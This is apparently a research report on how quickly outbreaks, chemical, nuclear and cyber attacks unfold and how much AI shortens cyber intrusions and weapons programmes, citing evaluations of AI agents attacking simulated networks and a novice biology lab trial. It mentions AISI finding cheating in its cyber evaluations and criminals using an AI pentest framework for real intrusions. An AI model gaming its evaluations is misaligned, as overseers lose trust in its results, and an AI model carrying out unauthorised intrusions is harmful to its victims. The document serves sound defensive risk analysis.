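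The factor of 5.7 applies only at the moment of detection. If the authorities then stop the spread, the whole outbreak is about 5.7 times smaller. If their measures fail, roughly the same number of people eventually catch the disease, and early detection only gives hospitals and vaccine makers ten more days to prepare. A delay of twelve days between detection and effective measures multiplies the infections by eight, which more than cancels the benefit of detecting the outbreak ten days earlier.

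Wastewater testing could detect an outbreak before patients reach hospital, because many infected people shed virus into the sewers. A PCR test, which searches for one known stretch of genetic material, is the simplest method and has historically been the cheapest, according to the Center for Health Security (2026). Metagenomic sequencing reads a sample of all the genetic material present, so it could reveal a virus nobody was looking for, but it has been slower and more expensive.

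CASPER, a US sequencing network, produced its fastest result so far on 16 March 2026, when it notified a local health agency about measles in a sample from 9 March (SecureBio Detection, 2026). The organisation sees a way to cut those seven days to five, and eventually to three with much more money. The network has also detected a single measles case in an area with more than a million people, but SecureBio Detection acknowledges that nobody knows how many other cases the network missed.

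The sensitivity of wastewater sequencing varies widely. In *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues compared earlier studies, adjusting for differences in infection rates. They estimated that if 1% of a population caught COVID-19 in a week, between one in 4 million and one in 2.6 billion of the genetic fragments read would come from the virus. Even after laboratories try to concentrate the viruses, most of the material comes from other organisms. *Sequencing the wastewater virome* cites a study in which fewer than 0.6% of the fragments were viral.

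Laboratories can first enrich a sample for a chosen list of viruses. For a virus like the one that causes COVID-19, Grimm and colleagues estimate that enrichment would cut the yearly cost of detection 24- to 29-fold, if the aim is to find the virus before 0.01% of people have caught it. However, enrichment may make viruses that aren't on the list harder to find. Aircraft are another promising source of samples. McLaren (2026), in *Metagenomic sequencing of composite airplane wastewater for surveillance of emerging viruses*, points out that they carry long-distance travellers, who can spread a new virus quickly, and preliminary results suggest that human viruses make up a larger share of the genetic material in aircraft waste than in city sewage.

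Greater sensitivity and faster laboratory work both reduce the number of infections that occur before an outbreak is confirmed. In a city of one million people, an outbreak that starts with one infection and doubles every four days reaches 100 people, or 0.01% of the population, after about 27 days. If the virus is first detectable at that point and the laboratory takes a week, there are about 340 infections when the result arrives. Cutting the week to three days halves that to about 170. If the virus is detectable at ten infections and the laboratory still takes a week, the total is about 34. Sensitivity helps more in this example, but a tenfold improvement would take roughly ten times as much sequencing unless laboratories find a better method.

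Vaccines come much later. The 100 Days Mission, which the G7 countries backed in 2021, aims to have vaccines, treatments and tests ready within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat. Britain approved the first fully tested COVID-19 vaccine 326 days after the virus's genetic sequence was published.

Progress is clearest for viruses that researchers have already prepared for. Rwanda declared an outbreak of Marburg virus on 27 September 2024 and began vaccinating nine days later. Uganda started a vaccine trial in February 2025, four days after declaring an outbreak of Sudan virus, a relative of Ebola. Both countries used experimental vaccines that already existed, so their speed is weak evidence of how quickly a country could vaccinate against a new virus. Some work on new vaccines has also lost support. In August 2025, the US government began to wind down 22 projects worth nearly $500 million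 that used mRNA, the technology behind the first COVID-19 vaccine approved in Britain.

Even a 100-day wait for a vaccine is long when infections double every four days. Unchecked, one infection would become about 33 million in that time. If distancing, isolation and masks lengthened the doubling time to 20 days, infections would grow only 32-fold. A threat model should therefore count a fast vaccine as protection mainly when other measures can slow the outbreak until the vaccine arrives.

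### Chemical and nuclear attacks

After a chemical attack, rescuers have minutes to hours to help victims. They move people into clean air, remove contaminated clothing and support their breathing. Doctors have antidotes for nerve agents such as sarin, but not for every toxic chemical.

Doctors usually have to treat patients before they know which substance was used. Members of Aum Shinrikyo released sarin on the Tokyo subway at about eight in the morning, and about three hours later police announced that the substance was sarin. By then hospitals had been treating patients for more than two hours based on their symptoms. St Luke's hospital received 640 people that day, and some of its staff became ill from vapour on the patients' clothes.

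Antidotes therefore have to be stored nearby before the attack. The United States keeps containers of nerve agent antidote at more than a thousand sites, mostly hospitals, so that over 90% of the population lives within an hour of one. A central warehouse that delivered in twelve hours would work well for anthrax antibiotics, but nerve agent antidotes sent that way would arrive too late for most victims.

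Some chemicals stay dangerous long after the emergency is over. In March 2018 attackers poisoned a former Russian spy and his daughter with a nerve agent in Salisbury, England. Both survived, but the attackers had discarded a perfume bottle containing the poison. Nearly four months later a local man gave it to Dawn Sturgess, who died in July. The authorities had identified the nerve agent within days, and finding the bottle at any time in the months that followed, before she was given it, would have saved her.

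The damage from a nuclear blast cannot be undone, but rescue and medical care can save some injured people, though burns patients would far outnumber specialist beds. The best remaining chance to prevent large-scale harm is to protect people from fallout, the radioactive dust that settles downwind.

Radiation from fallout drops quickly at first. As a rule of thumb, it falls tenfold for every sevenfold increase in time since the explosion, so after seven hours it is a tenth of its level at one hour, and after 49 hours a hundredth. US guidance is therefore to get inside a solid building before the fallout arrives, which may take ten minutes or more, and to stay there for at least 24 hours unless officials say otherwise. After 24 hours, the radiation outside is about 2% of its level at one hour.

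Investigators would also try to establish who was responsible, partly by analysing the debris. This could take days to months. It wouldn't help anyone already injured, but it could prevent further harm if the attackers have a second weapon, or if a government is about to retaliate against the wrong country.

### Restoring computers

After a cyber attack, defenders isolate infected machines to contain the damage, patch the flaw that let the attackers in, and restore systems from backups. A backup can return wiped software to exactly its earlier state, while no medical treatment is certain to restore a patient's health completely.

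Patching a flaw helps keep new intruders out but doesn't remove one who is already inside. In the 2025 attacks on Microsoft's SharePoint software, intruders stole cryptographic keys that let them return even after victims had installed the patch, so victims also had to replace the keys. Kutscher warns that BRICKSTORM, the backdoor on network equipment, routinely survives reboots and standard clean-ups. If defenders restore systems before finding every way an intruder could get back in, they may have to restore them again.

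Recovery times from well-known cases range from days to more than a year.

| Victim | Year | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Colonial Pipeline, US fuel supplier | 2021 | Five days until the pipeline restarted |
| Maersk, Danish shipping company | 2017 | Ten days to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers |
| Jaguar Land Rover, British car maker | 2025 | About five weeks until production began to restart |
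| British Library | 2023 | Eleven weeks until a basic version of the main catalogue returned, over a year for some other services |
| Ireland's public health service | 2021 | Four months to restore nearly all applications |

These times aren't directly comparable, because a pipeline can restart while office computers are still down, but they show that recovery usually takes far longer than the attack. A decryption key doesn't end the emergency. The criminals who attacked the Irish health service gave it the key for free after six days, and recovery still took four months.

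Kutscher reports that in 2025 ransomware groups systematically attacked backups, the systems that control logins, and the software that runs many virtual computers on one physical machine. He says this leaves victims with a choice between paying the ransom and rebuilding their systems. To do the most good against these attacks, detection may have to come before any encryption starts, because a victim who notices the intruder only after the backups are gone can't restore from them. Kutscher recommends keeping backups outside the company's normal login system, in storage that nobody can alter.

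Maersk nearly lost its central record of users and computers when NotPetya destroyed every copy except one in Ghana, where a power cut had disconnected the server. A surviving copy isn't always enough. The British Library had secure copies of its digital collections, but the attackers had destroyed many of the servers it needed to run them.

Some harm is permanent, such as a competitor learning a stolen design. Repairing physical damage requires new equipment. In 2014 the German government's cyber security agency reported that hackers had caused massive damage at a steelworks, where operators could no longer shut down a blast furnace properly. After the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid, engineers restored power within hours by going to the substations and switching it back on. The hackers had also disabled communication devices there, so staff had to run parts of the network by hand for months.

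Cyber attacks can also contribute to deaths. In June 2024, criminals attacked Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for London hospitals. A year later, King's College Hospital confirmed that a patient had died unexpectedly during the disruption and that a long wait for a blood test result was one of the contributing factors. A threat model that treats all cyber harm as repairable would leave out such cases.

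### Reporting deadlines

Laws on reporting attacks mainly help people other than the first victim. Their main deadlines start when somebody recognises the problem, so they do not shorten the time before discovery.

| Rule | Who reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| NIS2, an EU directive | Organisations in important sectors such as energy, transport and health | Early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, fuller notice within 72 hours, final report a month later |
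| CIRCIA, a US law | Operators of critical infrastructure | 72 hours after reasonably believing that a serious incident has occurred, 24 hours after paying a ransom |
| International Health Regulations | Governments, to the World Health Organization (WHO) | 48 hours to assess an urgent event, then 24 hours to notify the WHO if it may be an international emergency |

The American deadlines will not bind anyone until CISA, the US cyber security agency, issues a final rule. CISA published a draft in 2024 and later moved its target for the final version to May 2026. EU countries were supposed to write NIS2 into national law by October 2024, but many missed the date. Amendments to the health regulations took effect for most countries in September 2025. They added a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", and kept the 24-hour deadline. The United States rejected the amendments.

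None of these deadlines is short enough to warn others about the quickest cyber attacks. WannaCry spread for seven hours before the kill switch stopped it, so every victim could have met the 24-hour deadline and still reported too late to help anyone. Deadlines can help more against slow campaigns, but only if somebody discovers the intruders early. The hackers behind the 2015 blackout in Ukraine were in the utilities' networks for months beforehand. If one utility had found them early and reported them within 72 hours, the other utilities and the government could have had months to act.

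In an epidemic, the 72 hours that governments have to assess and report an event are short compared with the other delays. If infections double every four days, they grow by about 70% in 72 hours. The WHO learned of the cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019 and declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020. At the same rate of growth, infections would have multiplied about 180-fold in those 30 days.

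## How much does AI shorten cyber attacks and the defence against them?

AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and runs commands by itself, can now carry out long stretches of a network intrusion in a few hours to two days. The best evidence comes from undefended simulated networks, and much of it shows whether an agent succeeded but not how long it took. AI also helps defenders, most of all with reading logs and writing patches, but installing a patch still tends to take weeks.

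### Finding a way in

An intruder usually starts by looking for a flaw. XBOW, a company that attacks software to test it, compared two Anthropic models in 2026. Claude Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than the older Claude Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when it could read the source code, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. An attacker who misses fewer flaws presumably finds a usable one sooner, but nobody can convert these percentages into hours.

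The next stage is building an exploit. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, which tests AI models for security risks, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 100% on individual tasks in vulnerability research and exploitation. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 85%.

In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimates the length of cyber task that a model completes 80% of the time. The estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 16 minutes. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the figure for the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and two models released later exceeded the trend. The estimates for long tasks are uncertain because the test suite contains only six tasks of eight hours or more.

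The 16 minutes is how long a human expert would need for the task. The model may take two minutes or two hours, so these figures don't measure the speed of an attack. A longer horizon means that attackers can give the model bigger tasks, which may or may not get done faster.

AI models can break into a weak enough target in less than a minute. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) ran four models 100 times each against a server with three deliberately insecure services. When a model broke in, its first success came after roughly 15 to 30 seconds. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite completed the whole attack in 85 runs, Claude Sonnet 4 in 61, GPT-4o-mini in 56 and a small open model, qwen2.5-coder, in 25. Claude's other 39 runs stopped early because Anthropic's service was overloaded, so it succeeded in every run that wasn't cut short.

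All four models were old or small by 2026 standards, which suggests that attackers can attack an easy target quickly without the best AI. But the half-minute is a poor guide to how long ordinary intrusions take, because one of the services let in anonymous visitors and another had a weak password. The instructions also listed the phases of the attack, and the test software pushed a model onwards whenever it got stuck. The models ran standard hacking tools that people use too, so the study doesn't show how much time the AI saved. GPT-4o-mini used 98 different strategies in 100 runs. This variety may be more worrying for defenders than the speed, because detection software that looks for a familiar sequence of actions would struggle with it.

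AI probably saves less time when an attacker has to persuade a person to get in. Kutscher reports that intruders used voice phishing, talking somebody into granting access over the phone, in 11% of Mandiant's 2025 cases. AI can help an attacker approach many more people at once, which shortens the wait for the first success, but it doesn't speed up the individual calls.

### Moving through a simulated network

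Once inside a network, an intruder has to get from the first computer to the valuable ones. AISI tested this with The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network of about 20 computers. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the goal as stealing sensitive data from a protected internal database. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete the attack's 32 steps.

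AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten runs. It averaged 22 steps, while Opus 4.6 averaged 16. A later version of Mythos Preview finished six of ten runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished two in AISI's first report, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, and three in a later one. AISI's posts on these results plot progress against tokens, the units of text that a model processes, and give no running times. The 20 hours therefore can't be compared with an AI time to measure a speed-up.

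AISI spent five months building a harder test, Zero Energy, a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way through. It published the results on 1 December 2026. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports the running times, and Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the run counts.

| Model | Runs that reached the goal | Median time | Median cost |
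|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the test. Because the network was the same each time, the drop from 42.6 to 15.4 hours must come from the change of model or from the way OpenAI ran it. The drop is therefore better evidence of acceleration than the yearly industry figures, though it compares one AI with another. AISI did not measure how much either model would help a human attacker.

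Several features of the test favoured the models. Nobody was monitoring the network or responding to alarms, and OpenAI's usual safeguards and one of the standard Windows protections were off. A configuration mistake also let the models reach internal systems from the start, so the hours exclude most of the work of getting in. AISI had reported in July that it found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, which is a reason for caution about success rates in general. But AISI calls the Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), because larger budgets and better supporting software would probably improve them.

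Peter Haigh, of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* also quotes him as saying that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some UK company networks by themselves.

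The effect of a 15-hour timescale on a defended network would depend on how quickly its defenders detect and respond to an attack. The table applies the interruption formula to the three Zero Energy times, using invented response times. The detection rate of 0.5 an hour was assumed earlier for a fast intrusion, and the rate of 5% a day follows from a median dwell time of 14 days.

| Length of intrusion | 0.5 an hour, one-hour response | 0.5 an hour, 24-hour response | 5% a day, one-hour response |
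|---|---|---|---|
| 42.6 hours | Over 99% | Over 99% | 8% |
| 15.4 hours | Over 99% | 0% | 3% |
| 5.3 hours | 88% | 0% | 1% |

A team that watches its network closely and responds within an hour catches almost as many attackers, even against the fastest run. An equally watchful team that takes a day to respond, perhaps because the alarm goes off on a Saturday, goes from catching nearly every attacker to catching none. The team in the last column was already doing badly before the AI got faster.

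Faster agents may not be stealthier. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on evasion, against 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Last Ones didn't penalise models for actions that would have set off alarms, so its results don't measure stealth. AI attackers that take the same noisy actions in fewer hours may even be easier to notice.

Irregular also reports that Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets. This seems inconsistent with AISI's description of Zero Energy as hardened and with OpenAI's "Critical" rating, which requires a model to write working exploits for many hardened real-world systems, or to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, without human help. The three organisations presumably use "hardened" for different levels of protection, so a threat model should list the defences included in a test rather than rely on that word.

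### Attacks on real organisations

In November 2025 Anthropic reported a largely AI-run espionage campaign, but the most useful timing from real victims concerns ARTEX, free software released in July 2026. It connects AI agents to outside models so that they can run a penetration test, an authorised attack on a system to check its security. By August, criminals and spies were using it for unauthorised attacks. On 13 November the FBI warned that some of these intrusions had gone from initial targeting to privileged access, roughly administrator-level control, in under three hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*. Kiến Thức's *FBI cảnh báo tin tặc dùng AI tự động hóa tấn công* traces the figure to Microsoft data that the FBI passed on.

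Unlike breakout time, those three hours include the search for a way in. But "some intrusions" could mean the fastest few out of hundreds, and there is no comparable figure for similar attackers who don't use ARTEX. The FBI also says that ARTEX produces noisy traffic that may trigger alerts, but leaves defenders little time to coordinate a response.

ARTEX may have increased the number of attacks more than their speed. South Korean police arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations, mostly carried out with ARTEX, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*. When many victims need help at once, they compete for the same outside investigators, so response times can get longer even if individual attacks are no faster.

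Some published counts of ARTEX's victims may be too high. Attackers who had compromised a cloud backup service used it to target more than 2,250 of its customers. That number refers to attempted sign-ins, as IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* points out, though some news reports describe all of these customers as breached. The security company Huntress found at least 162 customers compromised, or about 7%. Two reports citing the security company CrowdStrike also disagree about the Chinese espionage group Vapor Panda. iAfrica says the group targeted over 200 organisations and compromised at least nine, whereas The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* says it breached about 140 in 11 days. The lower figure is safer to use until somebody explains the difference, especially as Amazon, which recorded ARTEX agents attacking its decoy computers,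 could not verify what the agents claimed to have achieved elsewhere.

Among the ARTEX users whose systems investigators examined, most chose cheap Chinese models, particularly DeepSeek's Flash family. The intrusions that took under three hours therefore don't seem to depend on access to Astra. Open models, which anyone can download, trail the leading models by only a few months. AISI found that the open model GLM-5.2 got as far on The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released less than seven months earlier. The NCSC expects open models to match Astra's cyber skills during 2027.

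### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

Attacks had been getting faster for years before AI could do much of the work. Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches resulted directly from AI. According to Kutscher, the vast majority of successful intrusions still came from basic human and organisational failures. Mandiant's investigators did see attackers using AI, including a password-stealing program that looked for AI tools on the victim's computer and used them to search for configuration files.

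The most striking industry figure, the 22-second hand-off between criminal groups, has little to do with AI, because the groups achieved it by installing tools in advance. AI use grew while hand-off times fell, so a chart of the two would misleadingly suggest that AI caused the drop.

Most of the fall in time to exploit had happened by 2023, when the average was five days. AISI says that even in spring 2024 the best models could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks, so AI can't explain that part of the fall. AI might explain part of the further drop in 2025, but so might a few well-funded groups that stockpile undisclosed flaws.

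CrowdStrike's claim that AI sped up breakouts in 2025 is harder to dismiss, although the average breakout time it reported had already halved by 2024, from 98 minutes in 2021. Attackers with stolen passwords, better tools or more practice would produce the same trend. The fall of about 40% in 2025 was the steepest so far, so something may have changed that year, and AI is a plausible cause. To show that AI was the cause, CrowdStrike would need to compare similar intrusions with and without AI in the same months, or the same groups before and after they adopted it.

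Mandiant's judgement is a good reason not to credit AI with the trends through 2025. It is a weak basis for predicting 2027 because it covers a period before ARTEX and the Astra models existed.

### Reading alerts and writing patches

Security teams generally receive more alerts than they can examine, so an attack can go unnoticed even when software has flagged it. Cadet and colleagues built a system that addresses this problem by analysing a malware incident in one to two minutes. In 17 malware scenarios, it recovered on average 94% of the facts an investigator would want with Claude Sonnet 4, and 89% with DeepSeek V3 at a fifteenth of the cost.

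The high scores depend on searches that people wrote in advance for particular kinds of attack and that the researchers checked against known attack data. The system first filters the logs with these searches, so a new kind of attack needs new ones. The system also analyses activity at set intervals. If it ran once an hour, an alert would wait half an hour on average before the AI's two-minute analysis began.

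Automated patching has also progressed quickly. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the two-year AI Cyber Challenge, in which teams built systems to find and fix flaws in open-source software without human help. In the final, in August 2025, the systems found 54 of the 70 flaws the organisers had planted and patched 43. They took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and produced patches for 11 of them.

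In October 2025 Google announced a similar system, CodeMender, which had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months. Google's researchers reviewed every patch before sending it, and each project's maintainers then had to accept it. A machine may write a fix in under an hour, but the time these reviews take depends on the people doing them.

### From a finished patch to a protected computer

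A patch protects only the computers that have it. Verizon's 2025 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations fully fixed only about 54% of known flaws in internet-facing devices, such as the routers that intruders like to hide on, during the year, and took a median of 32 days. The NCSC now advises fixing flaws within hours.

Some of this delay is neglect, but much of it has a purpose. Companies test updates before installing them because a bad one can do as much damage as an attack. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. A hospital or factory may also have to wait until it can safely switch a machine off. Companies that buy software have to wait for the supplier to release the patch.

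Finding software flaws faster adds work for staff who are already behind on fixing them. Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, treats a company's flaws as a queue. New software keeps adding hidden flaws, testers find some of them, and staff fix what they can of those. AI multiplies the rate of discovery, and the backlog grows whenever usable findings arrive faster than staff can fix them.

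A hypothetical company has 1,000 hidden flaws, gains 20 new ones a week, and has enough staff to fix 30 a week. If testers find 2% of the hidden flaws each week, they find 20, and the staff can fix them all. If AI triples the discovery rate to 6%, testers find 60 a week at first, and a backlog builds. The backlog peaks after 23 weeks at about 270 flaws, or nine weeks' work, and isn't cleared until more than a year after the discovery rate rises.

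The surge ends because testers can't keep finding flaws faster than developers create them. As hidden flaws run out, discoveries fall back towards 20 a week. Faghani distinguishes this temporary shock from permanent overload, which happens only if new flaws keep arriving faster than staff can fix them. AI could cause permanent overload by writing a lot of careless code, but not by finding flaws alone.

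In Faghani's model, overloaded staff also get worse at deciding what to fix first, so a dangerous flaw may wait behind trivial ones. Attackers in the model build exploits faster, which lengthens the exposure window, the time between a working exploit and the fix.

The model probably exaggerates the danger of discovery, though, because it counts only flaws in the backlog as a risk, not hidden ones. That is reasonable if attackers can't find the hidden flaws, but attackers with the same AI could. In the invented company, the total number of flaws falls from 1,000 to about 770 over the 23 weeks that the backlog grows, because the staff now have enough findings to work at full capacity. If attackers are searching too, the company is arguably safer with the backlog than without it.

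Faghani also simulates remedies in a network of 260 systems, where a few hubs connect to many others and AI has made discovery eight times as fast. Doubling the capacity to fix flaws leaves a risk score of 0.66. Segmentation, which divides a network so that an intruder can't move freely, leaves 0.83 when it weakens the connections by 60%, and the two together leave 0.62. Faghani says in the abstract that segmentation can work better than faster fixing in such networks, but in these results faster fixing lowers the risk more. All the inputs are invented, and Faghani offers the simulation only as a qualitative check on how the model behaves.

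### What happens when only the computing gets faster

AI can cut the time it takes to read logs, search code for flaws, draft a patch and run automated tests from days or hours to minutes, because these tasks are mostly computational. More computing power does little to shorten the other delays, which come from people and organisations, such as finding out who owns a server, getting permission to disconnect it, waiting for a supplier, and scheduling an update around patient care or production.

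Human tasks such as choosing victims and negotiating ransoms slow attackers too, but many of these happen before the first visible act or after impact. The Zero Energy runs suggest that the part in between, when defenders have their best chance to intervene, is largely computational.

Suppose a security team takes two hours to respond to an intruder, spending 40 minutes working out what has happened and 80 minutes reaching a manager who can approve disconnecting an important server. AI cuts the analysis to two minutes. With a detection rate of 0.5 an hour, the chances of interruption are as follows.

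| How the team responds | Response time | Four-hour intrusion | Two-hour intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analyse, a manager approves | 120 minutes | 63% | 0% |
| AI analyses, a manager approves | 82 minutes | 73% | 27% |
| AI analyses, rules agreed in advance allow disconnection within five minutes | 7 minutes | 86% | 61% |

If only the defenders adopt AI, their chances against the four-hour intrusion rise from 63% to 73%. If the attackers adopt it too and finish in two hours, the defenders' chances fall to 27%. Agreeing the rules in advance nearly restores the original 63%, and it requires a decision by managers rather than a better model.

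In the simulated three-layer defence described earlier, only about one alarm in eight is genuine, so automatically disconnecting systems at every alarm would interrupt about seven harmless activities for each attack. A company might accept that for laptops, which are easy to reconnect, but not for the systems that run an operating theatre.

The same arithmetic applies to patching, over a longer period. Suppose attackers and defenders learn of a flaw on the same day. Attackers need 20 days to build an exploit. Defenders need six days to write a patch, and a company then needs 24 days to approve and install it, so the company is protected after 30 days and exposed for ten. If AI lets both sides write their code four times as fast, the exploit is ready after five days and the company is protected after 25.5, so the exposure roughly doubles to 20.5 days. If the company also cut approval and installation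 to three days, it would be protected after 4.5 days, half a day before the exploit was ready.

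## How much does AI shorten the path to a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon?

AI can speed up the reading, planning, design and troubleshooting in a weapons programme, but not cell growth or deliveries from suppliers. The total time saved depends on how much of the programme is knowledge work and how many failed attempts good advice would prevent. The largest laboratory trial so far found little or no benefit for novices who used AI models from mid-2025. Developers report that newer models help more, but their evidence comes mostly from written plans.

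### The limit on what faster thinking can save

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job can save only the time that part takes. He was writing about computers with several processors, but Amdahl's law applies to any job. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast.

Suppose a weapons programme takes 12 months, with four spent on learning, planning and design and eight on physical work such as waiting for deliveries, setting up equipment and running experiments. If AI makes the knowledge work ten times as fast, those four months shrink to 12 days. The whole programme then takes 8.4 months, which is only 1.4 times as fast. Even if AI did the knowledge work instantly, the programme would take eight months.

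Better advice could also shorten the physical work by preventing mistakes. Suppose four of the eight months of physical work are spent repeating failed experiments. If AI halves those repeats, 6.4 months remain in total. Faster thinking could then save at most another 12 days, whereas preventing the remaining failures could save two months. In this example, more accurate advice would help the attacker more than faster advice.

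Failures can take up far more of a programme than that, as they did in Aum Shinrikyo's biological work. Good advice might have saved the cult years, but it couldn't have supplied a harmful strain, which Bleek thinks the cult probably never had.

Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, argues that most of the difficult steps are physical and that their chances of success multiply. If seven steps must all work and each has a 50% chance, fewer than 1% of attempts succeed. Olvera concludes that AI help with some of the steps would leave the overall odds extremely low. That holds if AI helps with one or two steps, since making one of the seven certain raises the figure only to 1.6%. But if AI raised the chance at every step from 50% to 70%, about 8% of attempts would succeed, about ten times as many.

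The effect on time would be much smaller. Somebody who can repeat each step until it works needs an average of two attempts per step if each attempt has a 50% chance of success, and 1.4 if the chance is 70%, so the work takes about 29% less time. AI could therefore make successful attackers much more common without making any of them much faster, and a threat model based only on speed would not capture that increase.

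### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI helps beginners in a real laboratory. Its 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had very little laboratory experience. The study randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, while the other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

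For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks modelled on making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they used was harmless, and staff gave them goals but no instructions. The main measure was the share who completed the three core tasks. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which participants had used AI.

| Result | With AI | Internet only |
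|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Forecast for the core sequence | 27% | 12% |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| The same, among those who attended at least 35 of 39 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The forecasts came from a separate survey of 30 forecasters with strong records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, which Parry, Williams and colleagues describe in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The forecasts were too high for the group without AI and especially for the group with it.

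AI may still have helped with individual tasks. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the results are also consistent with AI having no effect or lowering the chance of success. The AI group did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, which suggests that AI did help somewhat.

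So few people finished that the trial can't rule out a large effect on the core sequence either. Within the interval for that result, the AI group's true success rate could be up to 2.62 times the other group's, or about 17% against 6.6%, a gain of nearly 11 percentage points. In Righetti's model of lone attackers, AI that enabled another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan the attack, would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0%. The trial makes a 10-point gain in success look unlikely for mid-2025 models, but doesn't rule it out.

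The clearest time saving was in growing cells, where the AI group succeeded about six days earlier on average. This average counts people who never succeeded as if they had taken the whole trial, so part of the six-day difference arises because more people in the AI group succeeded, not because they worked faster. Participants also worked on several tasks at once. Hong and colleagues found no significant difference in time for the other tasks or for the core sequence.

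Participants with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the others did, but they asked for the right materials about as often, so their faster planning didn't prevent the failures that followed. This closely fits the Amdahl example.

Researchers disagree about why the novices failed. One explanation is that they lacked hands-on skill, which a better chatbot would do little to change. This fits with both groups rating YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, told Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and RAND later reviewed the transcripts and also found frequent bad advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. AI companies can fix wrong answers much more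 easily than a lack of hands-on skill, so the result for 2025 models may be a poor guide to later ones.

Participants in the trial also started with a fully equipped laboratory. A real attacker would have to buy materials and set up premises, which takes time and can attract attention. But the participants had only 156 hours in the laboratory and weren't allowed to study at home, while an attacker could work for a year.

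METR (2026), a research organisation that employs another of the trial's senior authors, reports that the trial took a team of four more than a year, and that companies released four new leading models while it was running. METR suggests running such trials about twice a year. At the present pace, evidence about laboratory work will describe models that attackers have already replaced with better ones.

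### Work at a computer

AI helps novices far more when the work is done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people without biology training eight sets of problems, with up to 13 hours for the hardest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI also beat experts, who had the internet but no AI, on three of the four sets with expert scores.

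Models working alone often did better than novices using AI. On a test of laboratory troubleshooting, experts scored 22%, novices with AI 28%, and recent models by themselves 55% to 61%, according to Hindustan Times. Novices therefore missed much of the help the models could give, and the uplift could grow as people learn to use the same models better.

These scores measure accuracy, so the 4.16 is not a speed-up. It also doesn't apply to laboratory work, where the comparable estimate was 1.4. Together, the two studies suggest that AI removes much of the difficulty of finding information and a smaller, uncertain part of the difficulty of carrying out the work.

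### What developers report about newer models

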